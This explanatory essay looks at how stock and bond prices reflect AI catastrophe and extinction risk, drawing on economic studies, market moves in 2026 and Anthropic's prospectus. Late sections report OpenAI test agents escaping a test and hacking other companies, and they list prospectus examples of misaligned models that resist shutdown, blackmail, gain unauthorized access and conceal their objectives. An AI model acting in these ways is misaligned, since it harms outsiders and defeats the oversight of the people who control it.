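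### Why betting on doom does not work

Traders normally correct a wrong price because they can profit from it. Suppose investors ignore the 1% yearly risk and value a share with a $4 dividend at $100. A trader who knows about the risk thinks the share is worth $80. The trader can *sell it short* by borrowing a share, selling it for $100, and buying one back later. If other investors soon agree and the price falls to $80, the trader makes $20.

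The company's results won't persuade them, however, because it will keep paying its usual dividends until the world ends. If the dividend and the share price both grow by 3% a year, buying the share back after ten years will cost $134. The trader will also have paid the share's lender about $46 to replace the dividends. The total loss is about $80, before counting any interest earned on the original $100. Even if the trader is exactly right about the danger, there is a 90% chance that the world will last those ten years. In the other 10% of cases, the trader wins the bet but can't collect or use the money.

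A *put option*, the right to sell a share at a fixed price, would cap the trader's losses, but only if the option's seller can honour it. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, points out that a nuclear war might have destroyed New York and Chicago, and with them some of the people who owed money on such contracts. He therefore doubts that option prices reliably show how likely investors think such a war is. This problem arises well short of extinction, since a war could ruin the sellers of options while leaving many of the buyers alive.

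An investor who already owns shares can sell them without needing anybody to honour a bet. But the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Spencer Jakab, quoted in The Billfold's *The Stock Market Isn't Worried About Nuclear War* (2017), described a school of thought in which selling makes no sense if the only possible outcomes are global nuclear war and nothing happening. After a war, the seller's bank deposit would be as worthless as the shares.

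The one exception to this argument is a seller who spends the money before the disaster. Somebody who expects extinction can also borrow for 30 years, spend the money now and never repay it if they are right. With a 1% yearly risk, a loan at 5% costs them about as much as a loan at 4% would cost somebody who expected the world to last. The advantage is modest, and a borrower who spends too much will be poor in the more likely case that the world survives. A fund manager can't do this for clients, because it benefits them only if they spend more themselves.

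So extinction risk can lower share prices, but mainly by making ordinary people less willing to save, and hardly at all through well-informed traders seeking profit. There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die early. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where the arrival of a new AIDS treatment that lengthened people's lives led them to save more. If people everywhere saved less because they feared extinction, investors would demand higher returns on both shares and bonds, which is why researchers have looked for signs of the fear in bond yields.

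### Share prices in the Cuban missile crisis

Investors probably came closest to facing annihilation in October 1962. On the evening of 22 October, President John F. Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, and said he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war to have them removed. American shares fell by 2.63% the next day, according to Finer. They had fallen by 6.95% on 28 May that year, for reasons that one contemporary observer called unfathomable.

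Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, collected Canadian and Mexican share prices from old newspapers. Canadian shares fell further on eleven other days in the early 1960s than on any day of the Cuban missile crisis, and Mexican shares rose on 23 October. Burdekin and Siklos found that uncertainty had a significant effect on the worst 1% of daily returns in Canada, Mexico and the United States. But they had no direct measure of investors' fears, so they used a statistic calculated from the returns themselves, which rises when extreme movements become more common. It is therefore hard to say how much of the effect came from the missiles.

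Investors may have stayed calm because they thought war unlikely. FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017) reports the economist Lars Christensen's view that investors understood how well the threat of mutual destruction would deter both sides. The missiles did leave Cuba without a war, but one peaceful outcome is weak evidence that war was unlikely, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

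The historian Niall Ferguson suggested instead that investors could not assess the economic effects of nuclear war, or saw no point in acting on the risk. Finer tested this by comparing 601 listed companies, divided into those with headquarters in the ten most populous urban areas and those based elsewhere. He chose this division because Americans surveyed expected an attack to hit the largest and most important cities first, and defence planners expected attacks on major cities as well as military bases. After adjusting for industry and other company characteristics, he found that shares in the big-city companies fell by 0.73 percentage points more on the day after Kennedy's speech. Among the larger half of the companies the gap was 0.99 points, and it reversed as the crisis eased. When he assigned companies to places at random, he rarely found a gap as large.

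Fear of a war that killed everyone could hardly have caused that gap. Such a war would have made New York and Nebraska companies equally worthless, so the ratio between their share prices would have stayed much the same. Investors seem to have been thinking about a war that would destroy some companies and spare others. Opinion surveys support this reading. Most Americans put their own chances of surviving a nuclear war at no better than even, but in 1963 a majority believed that the country could recover from one. The gap therefore shows that investors can price an unprecedented disaster if they expect some people to survive it, but it is not evidence of how they would treat extinction.

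People outside the stock market seem to have taken the danger seriously too. Burdekin and Siklos cite a finding that birth rates in the states closest to Cuba rose nine months after the crisis, which would make sense if people had briefly cared less about the future.

Share prices also moved surprisingly little when countries faced conquest. Burdekin and Siklos note that the main French and Polish share indices fell by less than 25% from their earlier peaks around 1940, although both nations were close to losing their independence. Somebody would clearly still have owned the factories after a conquest, but the old shareholders could not be sure it would be them.

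### When the disaster leaves survivors

An accident that ruins one company barely affects an investor who owns shares in a thousand. An insurer can also cover the loss, using the premiums of customers who had no accident that year. Neither diversification nor insurance would work for an AI-assisted attack that cut off the electricity in several countries for a month, because most companies would lose money at the same time and their insurers might be unable to pay all the claims.

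Economists have studied such events because they might solve an old puzzle. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott struggled to explain why American shares had earned so much more than government bonds. Ordinary recessions seemed too mild to make investors demand such a high premium. Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors feared rare but very deep falls in consumption. Finer describes how Robert Barro supported the idea in 2006 with records of economic collapses in many countries. Xavier Gabaix and Jessica Wachter later showed that the idea could explain several other puzzles if the danger varied over time.

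A disaster affects prices through the discount factor. In the usual model, an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, and how quickly depends on their *relative risk aversion*. If this number is 3, halving everyone's consumption makes a dollar 2³ = 8 times as valuable. Suppose such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening next year. A government bond pays $100 whatever happens, while the grocery chain pays half as much in the disaster and the developer pays nothing because the government has closed it.

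| Asset | Normal payment | Payment in the disaster | Expected payment | Price relative to the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bond | $100 | $100 | $100 | 100% |
| Grocery chain | $100 | $50 | $99.50 | 96.3% |
| Developer | $100 | $0 | $99 | 92.5% |

The developer's expected payment is only 1% lower than the bond's, but its price is 7.5% lower, because it fails to pay when people need the money most. If the disaster were extinction instead, all three would sell for the same price.

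This gives shareholders a stronger reason for caution than the average loss would suggest. Halving the chance of the disaster would raise the developer's price, relative to the bond's, by 3.6 percentage points. An investor who cared only about averages would put the benefit at half a point. The difference could lead shareholders to accept a safety measure they would otherwise reject.

Even so, the market penalizes a company according to how much it would lose in the disaster, regardless of who caused it. An airline that would go bankrupt in a long power cut faces the same penalty as the developer, though it can do nothing to prevent the attack. If the government would rescue the developer because the army relied on its models, the developer's shares might even fall less than the grocer's. And as with damages, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm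 outsiders suffer.

A worse disaster has two opposite effects on prices. With a risk aversion of 3, a 90% fall in consumption makes a dollar 1,000 times as valuable, so even a remote chance of receiving one should matter a great deal. But many of the courts, banks and companies needed for payment would probably fail in such a fall. Somewhere between a severe depression and extinction, the second effect becomes larger than the first, and prices become less sensitive to the danger as the potential disaster gets worse.

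Investors also may not fear disasters as much as these models require. Finer used surveys and the history of earlier nuclear stand-offs to estimate a 9% chance that a crisis of this sort would end in nuclear war. He then calculated how risk-averse investors must have been for a version of Gabaix's model to fit the small market movements of October 1962. Their risk aversion would have been 2.00 if they expected war to halve survivors' consumption, or 1.41 if they expected a 90% fall. Gabaix and Wachter needed values between 3 and 6 to explain other features of share prices.

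Finer concludes that investors either underreacted, disliked risk less than economists usually assume, or held beliefs that the surveys did not capture. Any of these would weaken the penalty in the table. With a risk aversion of 1.41, a dollar becomes only 2.7 times as valuable when consumption halves, and the developer's price is 2.6% below the bond's.

Other economists have argued from option prices that investors worry less about disasters than Barro supposed. That inference depends on buyers expecting the options to pay out, so Finer's point about ruined sellers applies here too. An option against disaster may be cheap because buyers think disaster is unlikely or because they doubt they would be paid.

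### AI shares as protection against AI

The developer in the table does badly in the disaster, but AI might also cause hard times in which AI companies' owners do very well. If AI replaced most human workers, people who live on wages could become poorer while the companies selling the AI became richer. People who feared this might buy AI shares as insurance.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models this idea. Each year there is a small chance of a *singularity*, a sudden jump in AI's productivity that raises the economy's total consumption by half. The typical investor's share of that consumption halves at the same time, which leaves them with 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of their previous consumption. At the model's relative risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then about 3.2 times as valuable to them. Dividends from AI shares also grow to 3.2 times their previous level, while dividends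 from other shares grow by only a fifth. AI shares therefore pay out much more when the investor most wants money.

Investors could protect themselves completely if they could buy shares in every company that stood to gain. In Chen's model they can't, because founders and early backers hold much of the AI industry privately, and some of the companies that will profit may not exist yet. Investors therefore compete for the few AI shares they can buy, which pushes up their price.

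| Yearly chance of a singularity | Share of singularities that cause extinction | AI shares: price ÷ dividend | Other shares: price ÷ dividend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | none | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | none | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

In Chen's table, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares for each dollar of dividends if the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%. The ratio falls to 1.7 if a fifth of singularities would kill everybody. This is consistent with Andrews and Farboodi's result that the chance of extinction has no effect on the ratio of two prices. Extinction in Chen's table replaces singularities in which AI shares would have paid well, so it also changes what investors can expect if they survive. Adding a separate risk of extinction from an asteroid would leave the ratio unchanged for payments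 due on the same date.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly all of the paper, and Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote a preface that lists their mistakes. The agents missed relevant research, including Andrews and Farboodi's. They treated consumption after extinction as zero, though leaving it undefined would have been cleaner. A formal result about when people would choose to block AI development is wrong as written, which Chen blames partly on his own instructions. These errors don't undermine the comparison of share prices, but that comparison is sensitive to how the calculation treats later singularities. With the same inputs, the paper's simplified formula puts AI shares at about 76 times their dividends instead of 26.5, because it assumes that every later singularity would boost those dividends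 as much as the first.

The model also shows that such a motive could raise prices, but not that it has. The paper compares its results with the Nasdaq Composite index, which is weighted toward technology companies and has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. But part of that gap reflects growth in profits, and the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

In another recent model, AI that automated most human labour would raise the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds from 6% a year to over 20%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This is compatible with Chen's result, which compares AI shares with other shares. Investors could demand a much higher return from the average company while accepting a lower one from a company whose shares insured them against losing their jobs.

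If Chen's mechanism is at work, a developer's high share price may partly reflect fear of what it is building. The high price would also make it cheaper for the developer to fund that work. A developer valued at 26.5 times dividends can raise $100 from new shareholders by offering them about $3.80 a year in dividends, while a company valued at 13.3 times dividends has to offer $7.50. News that made mass unemployment more likely, without raising the risk of extinction, would make the next model even cheaper to fund.

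## What do bond and share prices reveal about investors' beliefs?

If fear of extinction made people save less, borrowers would have to offer them a higher *real interest rate*, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Investors can observe this rate directly in the yields of inflation-linked government bonds, such as American TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the government repays it. When people want to save less, demand for bonds falls, so their prices fall and their yields rise.

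### Why a boom and a disaster both raise interest rates

Economists often describe long-term real interest rates with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience to spend, δ is the yearly chance of a terminal catastrophe, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Lenders therefore demand more interest if they are impatient, if they think they may die before they are repaid, or if they expect to be richer by then and so to value the money less.

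In a 2023 essay that they later developed into their paper on asset pricing, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave a numerical example. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. No real rate in their data had exceeded 5%.

Fear of extinction has a much smaller effect. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the interest rate from 3% to 4%, and so would an increase in expected growth from 2% to 3%. A high rate therefore can't show whether investors fear extinction or expect faster growth. It also can't show which developer they think is dangerous, because the fear would raise the rate for every borrower.

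Even a large chance of upheaval may have only a modest effect on bond yields if investors are unsure when it will come. Suppose they see a 20% chance that, within 30 years, AI will either kill everyone or make people so rich that money no longer matters. They would pay 20% less for a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years. Because that discount is spread over 30 years, it raises the bond's annual yield by only about 0.75 percentage points.

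### What low rates suggested in 2023

The real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors were badly wrong or they thought *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was unlikely to arrive in the next 30 to 50 years. The researchers thought the evidence was strongest against transformative AI arriving within ten years.

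Anyone who thought investors were wrong could bet that real rates would rise, and the bet could pay out before any disaster if other investors changed their minds. Chow and colleagues estimated that, if investors were wrong, the potential profit in the market for American government bonds alone would be at least $1 trillion.

They supported the argument with data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where high real interest rates tended to precede fast growth. On that pattern, the American ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 pointed to growth of 2.6% a year. But inflation-linked bonds have existed only since the 1980s, so the data cover few separate decades, none with growth anywhere near 30%. In the later paper, Chow and colleagues added long-term inflation forecasts for 89 countries and got similar results.

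There is less evidence about fear of death. Besides the Malawi study, Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that shortens life to around 60 years. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This suggests people invest less in a future they may not live to see. However, a medical test gives much clearer information than a public argument about AI. People who fear a disaster they can't prevent may also plan for the case in which they survive.

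The formula also overestimates the level of rates. Without AI, the numerical case implies a real rate of 3%, but the actual 30-year rate was 1.6%. That error of 1.4 percentage points is larger than the effect of a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Low rates were good evidence that few investors expected 30% growth soon, but weak evidence about whether investors feared extinction.

Other critics questioned the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" can take different forms. For example, people may have more reason to save if they expect growth to bring new products they will want to buy, such as a treatment that slows ageing and goes on sale in 2040. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper lists this among several cases in which faster growth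 need not raise real rates. The paper still finds that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Several earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship.

Uncertainty can also lower bond yields. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more in case it makes them poor. They may also save more if they fear a catastrophe they could survive, since a safe bond would be especially valuable afterwards. So fear of a month-long power cut could lower yields while fear of extinction raises them, and the two effects could cancel out.

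Bond yields have not since come close to what explosive growth would imply. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, puts the average long-term Treasury yield in 2023 and 2024 at around 4.25%, including compensation for inflation. In March 2026, when Halperin recorded *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), he was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Even if yields did rise sharply, the cause might be borrowing by companies that are building data centres. They compete with other borrowers for savings, which can push up interest rates whatever lenders believe about extinction.

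### Bond yields around model releases

Looking at how rates change when news about AI arrives is one way to avoid the problem with their level. Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, from the debut of ChatGPT in November 2022 to a release in December 2025. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, or ten *basis points*, at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model. METR, which tests AI systems, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week early, for example.

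The researchers used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The researchers then drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often yields changed as much around those dates as around the real ones. The table gives the resulting probabilities, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A figure below 5% is the usual standard for ruling out chance.

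| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 after which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 after which forecasters expected it later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The evidence is strongest for good news and the shorter period. A second test, which keeps the release dates but shifts the bond data in time, gave 3% for good news over the shorter period and 12% over the longer one. The releases were close together, with 16 of the 30 dates in 2025. An average trading day falls in about two of the longer periods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one release from another. Other events could also have affected the results, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The results changed little when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one date, but became statistically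 insignificant when they left out certain groups of two or three.

By the Ramsey rule, a fall in yields means investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi used a more detailed version of the rule to calculate how much beliefs would have to change to explain the fall. If the whole fall came from growth expectations, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, assuming that γ is 2. If it came from extreme outcomes instead, the average release lowered their yearly chance by 0.098 percentage points.

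An extreme outcome here can be either extinction or extreme abundance, and bond yields respond to both in the same way, so the second figure does not mean that new models made investors feel safer. The figure is also implausibly large, adding up to a fall of 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. A probability can't fall below zero, so unless other news raised it between releases, investors must have started out believing that the chance of an extreme outcome was at least 2.9% a year, or about one in four over a decade.

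As another check, Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary government bonds with TIPS that pay out on the same date. The chance of extinction cancels out of the ratio between the two prices, just as it did for the developer and the grocery chain. But the ratio rose for bonds with many years to run, so a change in the chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Investors may also have expected lower inflation.

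### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Investors may expect AI to make the economy richer but many workers poorer. People who live on wages and own few shares might then save more and put the money in safe bonds. The economist Caleb Maresca modelled this in 2026. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year in the model, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

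A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had found that expecting such AI would raise interest rates substantially before it arrived. In that model, a household's wealth when AI is invented determines how much AI labour it controls afterwards. In both models, AI replaces human workers, so even the direction of the effect depends on further assumptions about who gains from AI and who buys the bonds. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality, arguing that rich people's wishes count for more in asset prices and that the economy could hardly grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

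The economist Ricardo Caballero offers another explanation, which does not require anyone to become poorer. Good news about AI makes wealthy households wealthier, and they tend to save a larger share of their gains. Some of those savings go into bonds, which lowers yields.

Both explanations depend on AI news making shareholders richer. But Andrews and Farboodi found that around the releases there was no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI developers. This is some evidence against both explanations, though share prices are so volatile that they could have missed a modest rise.

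Finally, AI might make government bonds safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argued that faster growth would improve the government's finances. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that AI may lower real interest rates in the medium term through better public finances and extra saving, even if it raises growth later. But if worries about government debt had eased, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it. Yields on highly rated companies' bonds also fell after good news about AI, which suggests the cause was not specific to the government.

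None of these accounts explains why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases were not very disappointing. Metaculus also asked whether human-level AI would exist before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 supposedly disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

### The opposite result for open-weight models

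Nearly all the models in that study were *closed*, meaning their developers kept the weights secret. Björkegren repeated an earlier version of the analysis with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones. Yields again fell by roughly ten basis points around the closed releases, but rose by roughly ten around the open-weight ones. For all 47 models together, the change was about zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically more reliable than the rise around open-weight releases alone.

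The bond data fit more than one explanation for the rise in yields. Somebody who thinks open-weight models are dangerous might conclude that investors agree, since a higher δ would raise yields. But investors may instead expect free models to spread the benefits of AI more widely, which would raise g, or expect many companies to borrow money for the computers to run them.

Björkegren's results also cast doubt on whether AI progress itself moves yields. The yield changes differed little with how good a model was, how close it came to the best available, or whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI. The finding about forecasts contradicts Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, yields still fell mainly around good news, but the result was less significant. With so few releases to study, the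 results depend heavily on which ones a researcher includes.

### Which AI risks affect share returns?

Bond yields reflect what investors expect for the whole economy, so they can't show whether investors treat some companies as more exposed to AI risk than others. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) looked for such differences by testing whether the shares most exposed to an AI risk earn a risk premium.

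Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. She used a statistical model to sort their vocabulary into 18 topics and kept the 14 that were often about harm from AI. She then compared the wording of these topics with seven categories of harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from earlier research. Four categories matched at least one topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

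For each of the four, Shen measured how much coverage appeared each day and how far that amount differed from what recent coverage predicted. She estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with these surprises, then checked whether the most sensitive shares earned different returns the following month. The tests covered roughly 3,700 companies in an average month.

Only misinformation had a reliable effect on returns. In the main comparison, the shares that responded most positively to unexpected coverage of misinformation earned between 0.49% and 0.57% a month more than those that responded most negatively, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The effect was also statistically significant in all 30 of Shen's main regressions. Simple comparisons between groups of shares gave weaker evidence, because only 24 of 75 variations were significant even at the lenient 10%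 level.

Differences in sensitivity between shares also barely lasted. In the month after Shen sorted the shares, the gap between the top and bottom groups was only about a twentieth of its original size. If most of the original gap came from chance movements in the earlier months, it is unclear what risk investors were demanding extra returns for.

The word "misinformation" is also misleading, because Shen's measure came from a single topic that was mostly about elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Its peaks coincided with events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. If more coverage had meant more danger, shares that rose with it would have protected their owners, and investors should have accepted lower returns on them. The returns were higher, so Shen suggests that the coverage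 was good news for companies because it made future AI rules clearer. This is plausible, but she arrived at it after seeing the results.

If Shen is right, investors care what governments will do about AI. But the study compared companies across the whole stock market and did not test whether investors could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one.

It also did not test whether investors price catastrophic risk, because none of the 14 topics matched the MIT database's category for AI safety and system failures. The newspaper had covered the subject, including in an article about a "Godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction, but such articles did not form a separate topic. With more coverage, the same method might detect a premium for disasters that some companies would survive better than others, but it could not detect one for extinction, because the discount factor for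 that state is zero.

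## How did share prices respond to the AI incidents, warnings and share sale of 2026?

The events of 2026 let us examine individual companies' shares more closely, because investors had to decide within hours what an accident, a warning or a prospectus meant for them.

### Accidents at a company without a share price

In July, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test and hacked into other companies. OpenAI paused training new models and promised stronger defences, but had resumed training by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*.

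The victims were outsiders, and in the British cases share prices hardly moved when a company harmed outsiders. But OpenAI's customers could also infer that its agents might ignore the limits set for them. Discoveries of this kind have cost airlines money after crashes. So a fall in OpenAI's value would have made sense even if investors cared only about future sales.

The effect on OpenAI's listed owners would have been hard to detect. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that OpenAI was worth $1 trillion, Microsoft $4 trillion and SoftBank $200 billion, and that the break-in cut OpenAI's value by 10%. Microsoft's 24% stake would lose $24 billion, or 0.6% of Microsoft's value. SoftBank's stake of about 13% would lose $13 billion, or 6.5% of SoftBank's value. If Microsoft's share price typically moves by 1.5% a day for no clear reason, nobody could pick out a fall of 0.6%. SoftBank's fall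 would be easier to see, but its shares are also much more volatile.

The same difficulty applies to Alphabet and Meta. With daily moves of that size, an accident would have to take about 3%, or $120 billion, off the value of a $4 trillion company before the fall could be distinguished from chance. After a break-in that did far less harm, the share price could show no unusual move whether investors had counted the full cost or had never heard of it.

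A better test would compare the share price of the developer responsible for an accident with those of its rivals. The rivals' shares should rise if investors blamed that developer's carelessness and expected its customers to switch, but fall along with the developer's if investors thought all advanced models had the same weakness. That comparison will become easier once OpenAI and Anthropic are both publicly traded.

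### The sell-off of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow development of more powerful AI. Executives at OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft expressed similar concerns. An Anthropic employee had resigned the week before, saying AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. When markets opened on Monday, technology shares fell, but shares in some of the largest AI developers rose.

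| Share or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, part-owner of OpenAI | −11% |
| Intel, chipmaker | −6% |
| AMD, chipmaker | −4% |
| Nvidia, chipmaker | −3% |
| Amazon, cloud computing and retail | −1.6% |
| S&P 500 index | −0.6% |
| Meta, AI developer | +1.4% |
| Microsoft, cloud computing and part-owner of OpenAI | +1.6% |
| Alphabet, AI developer and cloud computing | almost +2% |

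The figures for SoftBank and the chipmakers come from the Los Angeles Times. Those for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet are late-morning prices from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The fall in the S&P 500 is an early reading from CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. The differences between companies' price moves are therefore approximate.

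Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation based on spending rather than danger. If AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the income from those they already had. He compared this to Amazon, which built fewer warehouses after the coronavirus pandemic and had much more cash left over.

A cloud company that took in $150 billion a year after running costs and spent $120 billion of it on data centres would have $30 billion left for shareholders. If it cut that spending by a quarter, it would have $60 billion left, and its suppliers would lose $30 billion of sales. It would also earn less in later years because it would have less computing capacity to rent out. Its share price would rise only if investors expected the savings to exceed the lost earnings.

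Luria's explanation fits the split in share prices better than fear of an accident does. Meta and Alphabet did about two percentage points better than the market, and so did Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI. They should have done worse than the market if investors had become more afraid of a survivable catastrophe that would ruin the company responsible. Alphabet also gained about 5% against Nvidia in one morning, whereas a greater fear of extinction should have lowered all share prices without changing the ratios between them.

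Investors heard a warning and a proposed remedy at the same time. The warning might have lowered developers' share prices and the prospect of a safer industry might have raised them, so the two effects could have cancelled out. But a safer industry should also have helped the chipmakers, so the expected loss of chip sales is still needed to explain why their shares fell.

If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, a rise of ten percentage points in its probability would be enough to explain a 3% fall, so investors did not have to think a slowdown likely. Luria himself doubted that the developers were slowing down, since none had announced a halt to training. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, also told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no material slowdown. Existing models could keep earning money during a pause.

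Other explanations fit part of the pattern. The technology analyst Dan Ives argued that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Luria suspected that the two leaders wanted to shape regulation to keep competitors out. Ives's argument would explain Meta's rise well, but Luria's suspicion would explain a rise in Microsoft better than one in Meta.

Amazon's fall is harder to explain, because Alphabet rose even though both companies spend heavily on data centres and have invested in Anthropic. Oil may have contributed to the difference, since expensive fuel raises Amazon's delivery costs and Brent crude passed $108 a barrel that morning. The yield on ten-year American government bonds also touched 5%, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Such news can account for much of the general decline, but it does not explain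 as well why chipmakers fell while Alphabet rose.

SoftBank's 11% fall also had a cause specific to the company, the delay of OpenAI's listing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it was an "ill-advised moment" for a share sale and that OpenAI would not list in 2026. A listing would have given SoftBank a market price for its stake and an easier way to sell some of it. The fall therefore combines the effect of the delay with whatever investors thought about slower AI development.

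Nvidia's share price later fell about ten times as much over doubts about its chief executive's future as it had after the warnings from the heads of the leading AI companies. The price reached a record in October, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. By 11 November it had fallen 27%, as investors worried that the chief executive, Jensen Huang, would have to leave during an investigation by the company's board. It dropped another 9.7% in early trading on 12 November, when he resigned.

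Investors also distinguished between companies that day. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, fell 10.9%, but Nvidia's competitors Broadcom and AMD rose 5.2% and 2%. Investors can tell a problem at one company from a problem across its industry when they understand the cause, but an accident inside an AI model may be much harder for them to judge.

### How Anthropic's filing turns catastrophe into a cost

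Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, appeared on 26 October. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell buyers about *risk factors*, the things that could reduce the value of their investment. The Associated Press, in a report published by Mint, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 pages of them out of more than 250.

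Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. The company acknowledged that people inside it shared this concern, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. It also warned that models could act harmfully at scale without human intervention. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* includes resisting shutdown, blackmail and gaining access to other organisations' systems among its examples of misaligned behaviour.

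These dangers threaten people in general, so to describe them as investment risks, Anthropic had to explain how they could cost the company money. Much of its explanation concerns reputation and regulation. Even if its own models did no harm, Anthropic wrote, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage". The public might turn against the whole industry, and governments might impose sweeping rules.

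This gives Anthropic's shareholders a reason to care about other developers' safety. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of an accident, and an accident at any of them would reduce Anthropic's value by $300 billion. If Anthropic halves its own risk, it saves its shareholders an expected $1.5 billion a year. If all five halve theirs, the expected saving is $7.5 billion a year. Anthropic's shareholders would gain more from a rule that binds every developer than from the same precautions at Anthropic alone. But each developer would still be tempted to let the others pay for precautions.

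Lawsuits are a more direct cost. Anthropic wrote that people could sue it over harm its models caused, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

A third group of warnings concerns Anthropic's ability to control and sell its products. Its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research. Misaligned models could undermine that work or put vulnerabilities into later models. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment, because some have learned to conceal their objectives. In *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, the political writer Carpenter (2026) mocked one passage for its understatement. The passage describes flaws passing undetected from one generation of models to the next, then ends by warning that Anthropic might be less able to deploy useful models.

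The law is partly responsible for such language. A risk factor describes threats to the buyer's money, so a flaw that could kill people appears as an obstacle to sales. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic told the public little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposed a second prospectus for them. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) similarly complained that securities law protects people who buy the shares but that nobody consulted everyone else. Both criticisms concern the purpose of investor disclosure, so a longer or franker list of risk factors would not answer them.

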